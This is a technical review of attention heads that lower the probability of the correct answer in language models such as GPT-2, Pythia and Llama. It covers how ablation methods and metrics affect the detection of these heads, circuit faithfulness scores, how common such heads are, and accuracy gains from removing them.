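| What the head does | Zeros | Mean over sentences with many other names | Output on the swapped prompt |
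|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the name that is the answer by 1 | +1 | About +1 | +2 |
| Lowers the first name in the sentence by 1 | +1 | About +1 | 0 |
| Lowers "Mary" by 1 on every prompt | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the swapped prompt doubles the gain because the inserted output lowers "John", so half of the measured effect comes from the replacement. In the bottom row, the mean and the swapped prompt both preserve the suppression, so the head seems to have no effect.

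Large effects often remain when the removal method changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that matter for grade-school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3% when means did. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the first MLP layer highest for factual recall whether it used zeros, means or outputs from another prompt.

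Zero ablation and mean ablation agree more closely in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement. The resulting drops in accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activation is close to zero, so the two methods do nearly the same thing. GPT-2's averages are often well away from zero, which makes zero ablation especially risky in the GPT-2 family, where the best-known negative heads were found.

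The damage from resample ablation depends on how closely the replacement prompt matches the original. Outputs from unrelated text can do more damage than zeros or means. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the values inside Mistral 7B's attention layers. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with means and 48% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random characters, random tokens or generated text.

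### How the output is scored

Zhang and Nanda missed L11H10, a head that suppresses the correct answer, when they scored by probability. After they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the model gave the original answer, "Mary", an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a suppressing head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03. The average head had an effect of +0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and a suppressing head counted as detected only if its effect was at least two standard deviations below that average, which is −0.027 or lower. L11H10's effect was −0.022. They did detect it on the same prompts when they scored by logit difference or by KL divergence.

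When Zhang and Nanda used a stronger corruption, replacing all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and measuring by probability detected neither of the negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10. Measuring by logit difference still detected both.

Removing a head from an intact run has the opposite problem: the probability may already be too high to rise much. If the head had lowered the logit of "Mary" by 1, removing it would raise a probability of 0.49 to 0.72, but would raise 0.98 only to 0.99. Zhang and Nanda recommend against using probability in general, but the objection is strongest when the correct token's probability starts near zero or one. In IOI, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of about 0.49, which can still rise substantially.

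Accuracy can hide even more of an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it misses any change too small to alter the ranking of the answers, and credits only the component that happens to change the ranking. GPT-2 small already ranks "Mary" above "John" on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so removing L10H7 could raise that share by at most 0.7 percentage points, however strongly the head suppresses "Mary".

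Logit difference avoids these limits but leaves out every token other than the two it compares. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run. For a negative component, the useful scores are the target's log-probability, its logit and the rival token's logit. The log-probability shows whether the target became more likely, and the two logits help to show why.

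### Direct effects, total effects and overlapping heads

A head's direct effect can differ from the result of removing it because later components respond to the removal. In the stripped-down IOI circuit, for example, the gains from removing L10H7 and L11H10 separately add up to only about a fifth of the gain from removing both.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain when removing or restoring a component fails to reveal its role. In an OR gate, either of two components is enough to produce the result, so removing one changes nothing, but restoring either one in a corrupted run has a visible effect. An AND gate needs both components, so removing either one has a visible effect, but restoring only one changes nothing.

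Two heads that suppress the same token and partly make up for each other's removal behave somewhat like an OR gate, so restoration is a useful complement to removal. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads by restoration when they used logit difference.

Later components can also overcompensate, which makes a head that directly supports the target look negative. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect narrows down the explanation:

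| Direct effect on the target's logit | Target's probability after removal | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Rises | The head suppresses the target, and later components don't fully compensate |
| Lowers it | Hardly changes or falls | Another component takes over the suppression, or the head also helps the target through later components |
| Raises it | Rises | The head raises a rival more, later components overcompensate, or the final normalisation changes |
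| Hardly changes it | Rises | The head promotes a rival or acts through later components |

The direct effect is the better measure of what a component writes, but only the total effect shows whether the model would do better without that component.

### Picking the best of many heads

When researchers test hundreds of components, chance alone can make one look negative. Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task, and that each measured change in accuracy has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent, removing the head that looks most harmful will seem to raise accuracy by about 2.6 points on average, even though the expected gain on new prompts is zero.

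The problem grows when the search covers groups of heads, since GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three. Removing heads at random can also produce sizeable changes. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic performance rose by 0.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9%. A gain of nearly 5% would be only one standard deviation above the average for random removal.

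*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looked for heads that make models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer. It mean-ablated 40 to 50 heads in each of five models. In four of the models, ablating the best head reduced the error rate by at most 0.01 more than ablating a random head did. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating L18H19 lowered the error rate from 0.58 to 0.48, but it lowered accuracy on prompts without such a cue from 1.00 to 0.83.

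Groups of heads did much better in the same study, even on types of cue not used to choose them. The researchers ranked heads on three types of cue, then patched the top eight together on prompts with a fourth type. In Llama, this restored the original answer in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the cue. Random groups restored it in 1% to 6%.

Testing on held-out prompts removes the bias that comes from choosing the best result. Nguyen and colleagues first tested heads individually, then searched for small groups within the most promising ones. Their best held-out gain, 13.1 percentage points on arithmetic in the model SmolLM3, is hard to attribute to chance. The model's held-out gains on three other tasks, between 1.3 and 2.4 points, are less certain because held-out prompts still leave ordinary sampling error.

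A head can also pass a held-out test without being specific to the task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) chose the five heads with the largest effects on a copying task. On held-out prompts, their average effect was 0.412 nats (units of natural-log probability), compared with 0.029 for random sets of heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

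The chosen heads affected an unrelated arithmetic task as well as copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, which is within the range for random heads (−0.130 to 0.163). Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where an ablation can easily disturb all later layers. According to the study, general disruption may explain part of the result.

Controls are better when they closely resemble the chosen heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a model that temporarily does worse than chance at a name task during training. Replacing the output of selected copying heads improved the score on prompts with two names by 1.092. The researchers built 200 control groups from heads in the same layers that were similar on six measures, including how much they attend to names and how strongly they write at the final position. Replacing the output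 of these control heads changed the score by between −0.023 and +0.056. This is strong evidence that the selected heads in particular were lowering the model's score.

The choice of control can change the conclusion. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared heads in a vision-language model with 20 random groups from the same layers, and with 20 groups that also paid similar attention to the image. One set of heads beat every group in the second comparison but not in the first. Using more random groups also reduces the lowest p-value this kind of ranking can give, from 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 groups to about 0.004 with 250.

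Even the sign of an effect may depend on the sample. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) found that some connections between components get positive scores on one sample of a task and negative scores on another. The researchers recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the prompts and kept only the connections whose sign was stable. A researcher could apply the same test to a single head before calling it negative.

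### Circuits that score above the full model

When researchers assemble a circuit, selecting only the components with the largest positive effects gives an inaccurate description of the model. The IOI circuit from Wang and colleagues has 87% of the full model's logit difference, but 114% without its two negative heads. Removing these heads improves the circuit's performance but makes it a less accurate account of how GPT-2 small does the task, since the model contains both.

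A score near 100% isn't reliable either. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the same IOI circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's logit difference remained. Small changes to this method moved the score from below 0% to above 100%.

Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, although they described their circuit as connections at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues tried the method that best fits that description, ablating connections at particular positions, and the median score was well over 100%. Scores fell when they ignored token positions, and were generally lower when they replaced ablated outputs with outputs from another prompt than when they used mean outputs.

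The score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. On real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave substantially higher scores. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

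They argue that whether a circuit is correct depends on the ablation method. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, built by hand to compute what share of the preceding characters are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation deletes this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resample ablation leaves it intact, so the connection can be left out. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the part that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain which name.

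Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, separate two goals that earlier studies often mixed. One is to find parts that improve performance on a task, and the other is to find every part that matters, including those that hurt. Both of their scores start from the faithfulness of a circuit C compared with the full model N:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

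Here m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The benchmark then builds circuits C_k that contain a share k of the model's connections, from 0.1% to 100%, and computes

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a circuit performs better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases as the circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so its ideal value is 0.

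For example, suppose a model has four components that contribute +4, −3, +2 and +1 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. One researcher adds components to a circuit in order of signed effect, so the negative one comes last. Another adds them in order of absolute effect, so the negative one comes second. For simplicity, the table takes plain averages over the four circuit sizes.

| Components kept | Signed order | f | Absolute order | f |
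|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 1.00 | +4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +4, +2 | 1.50 | +4, −3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | +4, +2, +1 | 1.75 | +4, −3, +2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | All | 1.00 | All | 1.00 |
| CPR | | 1.31 | | 0.75 |
| CMD | | 0.31 | | 0.25 |

Choosing connections by signed rather than absolute score gives circuits that perform better but match the model less closely, because it discards the parts with important negative effects. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used absolute scores for this reason.

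Published results show how much the two goals differ. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B for a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. A CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two scores must come from different series of circuits. Presumably the method ranked connections by signed effect for one score and by the absolute size of the effect for the other.

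A CPR of 3.20 means that the circuits averaged more than three times the full model's logit difference, measured from the fully ablated baseline. This is possible only if ablating the rest of the model raised the logit difference. However, the benchmark replaces the missing connections with their values on a prompt that usually has a different answer. As in the swapped-prompt example, a suppressing component could then lower the rival answer and inflate the score. The high CPR is good evidence that components oppose each other in Gemma-2, but it probably overstates the effect of removing the negative ones.

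*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying strong negative components. In the example above, with two components, the absolute order gives 0.25, which is further from 1 than the signed order's 1.50, even though the absolute order correctly ranks the negative component second. The penalty disappears once the circuit also includes the components that the negative one works against.

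A practical compromise is to reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the strongest positive connections and choose the rest by absolute size. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* tried this and reduced CMD from 0.33 to 0.26 on one model and task. Another option is to score circuits by KL divergence, which also penalizes departures in both directions, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it picks up much variation unrelated to the task.

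Removing the circuit and keeping everything else is also a useful test. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) ran this test and its reverse on a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping only those heads and zeroing the others preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy, which makes them seem important, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The study suggests that such results can arise because other heads do the same job, or because zeroing the other heads removes some that interfere.

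### Checks for a claimed negative component

L10H7 is the best-studied case, so the table also shows how it fares on IOI.

| Check | L10H7 |
|---|---|
| The gain keeps its sign with at least two replacement values, including the output on a closely matched prompt | Passes with means and with outputs from sentences about other names |
| The target's log-probability rises, and separate logits show whether the target or a rival changed | The head lowers the logit of the name it attends to, but the main removal experiments report only logit differences |
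| The direct and total effects agree, or a joint removal explains why they don't | They agree in sign, and removing L11H10 as well shows why the total effect of removing L10H7 alone is small |
| The gain appears on prompts that played no part in choosing the component | The head also suppresses the correct token in repeated random sequences |
| The effect exceeds that of similar components from the same layers | Its negative copy score is 98%, against 12% for an average head, but that average isn't limited to its own layer |
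| The researcher also tests prompts with a different kind of answer, and ordinary text | The head helps when the answer isn't a repeated word, and it lowers the model's average loss on web text |

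## How common are such components across models and tasks?

Heads that sometimes lower the probability of the correct next token are very common, but heads that do so consistently over a whole task are rare. In GPT-2 small, most heads in the last three layers hurt the prediction on more than a quarter of the tokens in web text. In four Llama 3 models, at most 1.3% of heads hurt performance on a task in all ten runs of the same analysis. Copy-suppressing heads also occur in other GPT-2 and Pythia models, where some of them help on indirect object identification (IOI) instead of hurting.

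### How often does a head hurt the next token?

McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effect of individual heads on a random sample of OpenWebText and checked whether the loss on the actual next token went up or down. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2 small had a harmful direct effect on more than 25% of tokens. L8H10 and L9H5 were harmful on more than half, yet both lowered the model's average loss.

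Even a head that promotes a token can lower the correct token's probability in most cases while raising its log-probability on average. Suppose a certain token comes next in 30% of cases, and the head raises the model's probability for it from 20% to 30%. When that token does come next, its log-probability is 0.41 higher. In the other 70% of cases, the correct token loses an eighth of its probability, which lowers its log-probability by 0.13. Averaged over all cases, the head raises the correct token's log-probability by about 0.03.

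A high harm rate therefore isn't a sign of suppression. McDougall and colleagues list L8H10 among the model's negative heads, but not L9H5.

The harm rate also counts every effect, however small. A head whose output was unrelated to the next token would lower that token's probability about as often as it raised it, so it would be harmful on roughly half of all tokens. A rate of 25% or 40% is better than that, and mostly reflects how hard it is to predict the next token of ordinary text.

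A different measurement by McDougall and colleagues suggests that heads that mainly suppress tokens are rare in GPT-2 small. They removed each head's direct effect and checked whether the model's predictions became more or less spread out. Most heads concentrate probability on a few tokens. L10H7 spreads probability out more than any other head, and L11H10 and L8H10 also stand out for doing this. These three are about 2% of the model's 144 heads.

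Both measurements cover only direct effects. Every head in layers 0 to 8 except L8H10 has a smaller average direct effect on the loss than 10 of the 12 heads in layer 10. Earlier heads mostly act through later components, and neither measurement shows how often these indirect effects make a prediction worse.

### Finding heads that hurt a whole task

Heads that hurt on many tokens may still help on average, so the number of such heads can differ from the number a model would do better without on a particular task. Ablating heads one at a time can give the wrong count when heads compensate for each other's removal, as L10H7 and L11H10 do on IOI.

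*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adjusts all of a model's heads at once by multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 amounts to zero ablation. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. On mathematics problems, the correct text includes the worked solution, so the target is a long series of tokens rather than one.

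The fitted gates alone don't separate useful heads from heads that do nothing. A gate may stay near 1 because lowering it would make the correct text less probable, or because changing it has no effect at all. Nam and colleagues therefore add a weak push on every gate and minimize

−Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G_h)

Here x is a prompt, y is the correct text, G is the set of gates and G_h is the gate of head h. The inverse sigmoid σ⁻¹ increases with the gate, so a positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues limit this push so that it determines the gate values only for heads that barely matter to the task.

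They first fit the gates without any push. From that common starting point, they fit them again twice, once with a push towards 1, which gives the gates G⁺, and once with a push towards 0, which gives G⁻. Comparing the two results shows which of three roles a head has:

| Role | Gate when pushed towards 1 (G⁺) | Gate when pushed towards 0 (G⁻) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
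| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

If a head's gate ends at 0.1 despite the push towards 1, for example, the head has an interference score of 0.9.

An interfering head is nearly the same as a negative component, except that removing it helps the model with all other gates at their fitted values, rather than the intact model. G⁺ keeps every head that does no harm, so it is fairly close to the intact model, except that the other interfering heads are already off or turned down.

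Nam and colleagues checked the scores by switching individual heads on and off while leaving the other gates at their G⁺ values. Switching off the highest-scoring facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, and switching off irrelevant heads made almost no difference. Switching off interfering heads made the correct text more probable, until none of these heads were left.

### How many heads interfere?

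Nam and colleagues fitted gates for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of the 3B model, and Llama 3.2 1B. They used mathematics problems, multiple-choice commonsense questions, and a set of syntax tasks. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds for each model and task. The table shows the percentage of heads with an interference score of at least 0.5.

| Task | Interfering in | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B |
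|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | All ten runs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Syntax | At least one run | 57.2 | 51.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | All ten runs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Common sense | At least one run | 41.0 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | All ten runs | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | At least one run | 26.0 | 13.8 | 47.2 | 21.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. On mathematics, about ten of them interfere in every run and about 217 interfere in at least one. The first criterion is very strict, since it excludes even a head that interferes in nine runs out of ten, and the second is very lenient.

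The share in a typical run lies in between. Averaged over the models, 63.0% of heads are irrelevant to the syntax tasks and 25.6% are facilitating, which leaves about 11% that interfere or have no clear role. The same subtraction leaves about 8% each for common sense and mathematics. These remainders are approximate because a few heads score highly for two roles.

On syntax, 51% to 59% of heads interfere in at least one of ten runs, and at most 0.2% interfere in all ten. If a random 11% of heads interfered in each run, these figures would be about 70% and practically zero. If the same heads interfered every time, both would be 11%. The syntax results are therefore much closer to a random choice than to a fixed set. On mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B is closer to a fixed set, since only 13.8% of its heads interfere in at least one run.

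The set of useful, or facilitating, heads also varies between runs. The share of heads that facilitate in every run is below 5% on the syntax and common-sense tasks, except for common sense in Llama 3.1 8B, where it is 18.7%. On mathematics, the share ranges from 18.3% to 38.3%. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads facilitate or interfere in at least one run.

The number of harmful heads can also change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* found that early in the training of three Pythia models, between 4% and 17% of heads were harmful on IOI, meaning that replacing the output of any one of them helped the model predict the correct name.

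### Why a head's role can change between runs

Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or hurt depending on which other heads are active. In their view, a model contains several groups of heads, each sufficient for a task, and different runs converge on different groups.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and two heads each add 1 to the logit of the same one, which is correct 73% of the time. The best total to add is 1. The average loss is 0.69 with neither head, 0.58 with one and 0.67 with both, because together the heads make the model overconfident. Removing either head therefore lowers the loss, but then removing the other raises it.

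Any two gate values that add up to 1 give the same minimum loss, so small random differences between runs determine which head gets the lower gate and counts as interfering. Over ten runs, each head would probably count as interfering in some runs but not others.

Random error in the fitting could also cause variation between runs, especially for heads that matter little. For facilitating heads, though, there is evidence that the variation isn't only random error. In the instruction-tuned 3B model, Nam and colleagues used activation patching to find heads that carry information about a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. They then took each head's highest facilitation score over 10 to 20 runs. The heads they found by patching scored significantly higher than the others, so a high score in only some runs can still be meaningful. This comparison did not include interfering heads.

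Closing a gate also removes the head's average output, as zero ablation does, so an interfering head might lower the correct token's probability only because its average output is a poor fit for this task. Nam and colleagues add that their method doesn't show what a head computes, so it can't separate heads that suppress the correct answer from heads that promote a wrong one.

The heads that interfere in all ten runs are the best candidates for components that hurt a task regardless of what the other heads do. Each of these models has at most about ten such heads.

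### Similar proportions, different heads

Results for different models are very similar, even though heads have unstable roles. Nam and colleagues correlated the head scores of every pair of models for each task and role. The average correlation was 0.99, and the lowest was 0.95.

Nam and colleagues offer these correlations as evidence that the scores have similar distributions, that is, that about the same share of heads is facilitating, interfering or irrelevant in each model. For most pairs, the correlations can't mean that corresponding heads have the same role, because only the two 3B models have heads that correspond one to one. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has 512 heads, and Llama 3.1 8B has twice as many.

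Head scores from two runs, sorted from highest to lowest, can correlate highly even when different heads interfere in each run. For example, if 10% of heads interfere in each run, the sorted lists will look almost identical even if no head interferes in both.

The models differ in how much their heads change roles, which the distribution of scores alone would not show. On common sense tasks, 22.2% of heads interfere at least once in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 55.7% in the instruction-tuned 3B model. On mathematics, the figure is 13.8% for the original 3B model and 47.2% for its instruction-tuned version.

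### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium

These counts don't show whether the same kinds of heads recur in different models. The best evidence on this is about heads that suppress copied tokens, such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small.

McDougall and colleagues looked for such heads among the 384 heads in GPT-2 Medium by repeating the part of their weight analysis that tests whether a head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is predicting. The two heads that passed most clearly were among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name on IOI. This overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the test covers only where the heads attend, not how much of their behaviour copy suppression explains.

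They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which, unlike GPT-2, were trained without dropout and have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Copy suppression therefore requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix. The strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained separately, all of which use a shared matrix.

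### One head on two tasks

A suppressing head in GPT-2 Medium has a large effect on one task and almost none on another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the second task starts with an example question and its answer, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil.

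On IOI, L19H1 lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, much as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small. But L10H7 attends to "Mary", the correct name, while L19H1 attends to the second "John" and so suppresses the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues found that L19H1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head, so it is not a negative component on this task.

GPT-2 Medium apparently also has heads that hurt performance on IOI, since McDougall and colleagues found some whose output counts against the correct name. Suppressing a head in this model can therefore improve or worsen performance on the task, depending on the head.

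On the colour task, L19H1 contributes only about 1% of the logit difference. It usually gives less than 5% of its attention to the colours and most of it to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is doing nothing. The model always answers with one of the three listed colours, but it is right only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then forced L19H1 to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 78.1%, correcting more than half of the model's errors. When they also did this to three heads that resemble the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, accuracy reached 93.7%, and the model made no new errors.

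These gains show that L19H1 can lower the logits of wrong colours as well as names, so its small role on the colour task comes from where it attends. They don't show how well the model could do by itself, because the researchers had to know the correct colour to choose which colours the heads should attend to.

The three inhibition heads help on IOI but hurt slightly on the colour task. On IOI, they steer the name-copying heads away from "John". On the colour task, they attend to all the listed colours, including the correct one. Replacing their influence on the copying heads with influence from another prompt improved the logit difference on that task by about 1% to 3%.

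Merullo and colleagues also found that L19H15, one of the heads that copy the answer to the output, promotes an incorrect answer on certain prompts. The head helps on both tasks, but it attends too strongly to the word "brown" whenever that is one of the colours, which causes many of the model's errors. Averaging over the whole task would hide this, because the head is useful on most other prompts.

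The two tasks are unusually similar because both require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it. About 78% of the most important heads were the same for both. When Merullo and colleagues studied how the model completes a range of years, such as the dates of a war that began in 1732, only 3 of the 18 components involved, all induction heads, were also important for IOI. A head that suppresses names on IOI may therefore have no noticeable role on a task that doesn't involve choosing between words in the prompt.

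### Suppressing heads across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the IOI circuit through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. At many checkpoints, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the logit difference, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

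Copy-suppressing heads were part of the circuit in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In the other models, the name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Copy-suppressing heads appeared in the same period, although how quickly they developed and how strong they became varied by model.

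In these circuits, the copy-suppressing heads help the model predict the correct name. Tigges and colleagues explain that earlier components already predict both names strongly, and that the heads lower the prediction for the name that occurs more often, which on IOI is the wrong answer, "John".

However, their method would have favoured this result. When they analysed how the circuit works, they included a head only if it passed a test for its type and ablating it lowered the logit difference. A copy-suppressing head that lowered the logit of "Mary", the correct name, would have failed the second condition. The results show that helpful copy-suppressing heads recur across these model sizes, but they don't rule out harmful ones. McDougall and colleagues' weaker examples in Pythia do oppose the correct name.

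*Copying Before Suppression* identified individual heads that lower the wrong name's logit in three fully trained Pythia models. It replaced each head's output with an average over related prompts and selected the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. The table compares these heads with the suppressing heads in GPT-2.

| Model | Head | Name whose logit it lowers | Logit difference after removal |
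|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L10H7 and L11H10 | "Mary" (correct) | Rises |
| GPT-2 Medium | L19H1 | "John" (wrong) | Falls |
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | "John" (wrong) | Falls by 2.66 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | "John" (wrong) | Falls by 1.76 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | "John" (wrong) | Falls by 1.59 |

The three Pythia heads attend strongly to the second "John". These measurements show what the heads write, but not whether they attend to "John" because the model is predicting it, as copy suppression requires. None of the models depends entirely on its head, since each still preferred the correct name in at least 78% of cases without it.

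Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at directing suppression to the wrong name, since GPT-2 Medium does this and GPT-2 small doesn't. Pythia-160M makes this explanation less likely, because it has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, yet its head L8H9 suppresses the wrong name, "John".

The head that fills a given role can vary between training runs. *Copying Before Suppression* also examined two GPT-2 models from the Stanford project, trained in different runs, and found that a different head suppresses the wrong name in each. Tigges and colleagues found that heads can even exchange roles within one training run. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task in the same way.

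The same type of head therefore recurs, but its location and its effect on the correct answer vary. This also seems true of the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found near the end of different GPT-2 Medium and Pythia models.

### Larger and newer models

None of these studies counts interfering or copy-suppressing heads in a model with more than 10 billion parameters. The largest model Nam and colleagues examined has 8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models out of their circuit analysis because of the computation required.

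*Copying Before Suppression* tested both of those models on IOI, but only by replacing the residual stream at the second "John". In the fully trained models, this lowered the logit difference by about 4. The models evidently rely on information about the repeated name, but the experiment doesn't show how many heads suppress it.

Halawi and colleagues' experiment on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gives no count either, because they removed all the late heads together, including the helpful ones.

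These studies also give no such counts for model families released in 2025 or 2026. Nguyen and colleagues examined SmolLM3, a 2025 model, but searched for the best small sets of heads to remove and did not estimate what share of heads is harmful.

The share of attention heads that interfere has no clear trend with size across the models that Nam and colleagues tested. The share that interfere in every run is close to zero for both the smallest and largest models, while the share that interfere at least once rises with size on one task and falls on the other two. The models come from one family and span an eightfold range in size, which is too narrow to predict what happens in much larger models.

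Individual negative heads could also become harder to find as models grow, even if suppression remains just as common. Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally use more components for the same task. If many heads share the suppression, removing any one will change the output less.

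## Does removing them improve a model, and at what cost?

Removing a few attention heads can raise a model's accuracy on a task, usually by one to three percentage points and occasionally by more than ten. Whether removal harms performance on other tasks is less clear, because most studies that found such gains tested only the tasks the removal was meant to improve. They also scored whole answers rather than the probability of the correct token, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that removing the heads raised that probability.

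### Early results in translation and classification

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one head at a time in an English-to-French translation model. They scored the model by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. Zeroing changed the score significantly for only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which reads the English sentence. Removing four of those eight raised the score, by at most 0.24 points from a baseline of 36.05. At the paper's 1% significance level, about one head in 96 would pass by chance, so chance probably doesn't explain all four gains.

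They repeated the test on a different kind of text and found a correlation above 0.5 between the heads' effects on the two test sets. The correlation covers helpful heads as well as harmful ones, so it doesn't show that the four gains also occurred on the second test set.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found that disabling some attention heads improved BERT, an early Google language model, on all seven tasks for which they fine-tuned it. They disabled a head by making it attend equally to every token, which is milder than ablation because the head still writes an average of what it reads. With the best choice of head, disabling just one raised the score by 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the task. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

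If you disable each of 144 heads in turn and pick the best result, it will look somewhat helpful by chance alone. But on RTE and on MRPC, a paraphrase task, disabling a random head also helped on average, which can't be explained by picking the best result. These were the two smallest of the seven datasets, so fine-tuning may have given the heads attention patterns that fit the training examples but generalize poorly.

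Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for heads that help with some languages and hurt with others. They used XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, and fine-tuned it on English examples only. For each language, they estimated every head's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to accuracy when heads switch on in random order:

φ_h = average over orders of [V(A ∪ {h}) − V(A)]

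Here A is the set of heads already on, and V(A) is the model's accuracy with only those heads, minus its accuracy with none. A negative value means the head lowers accuracy on average. The importance score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning many heads takes the absolute size of a gradient, so a harmful head can score as high as a helpful one.

Held and Yang zeroed the heads whose values were clearly negative on 512 development examples, then measured accuracy on separate test data. On XNLI, a multilingual test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they removed four to nine heads per language. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by an average of 1.59 points. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili.

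The largest gain came from tagging parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about five of the twelve points didn't depend on choosing the right heads. Accuracy on this task rose for only six of the 13 languages. For the others, including English, the method found no harmful heads.

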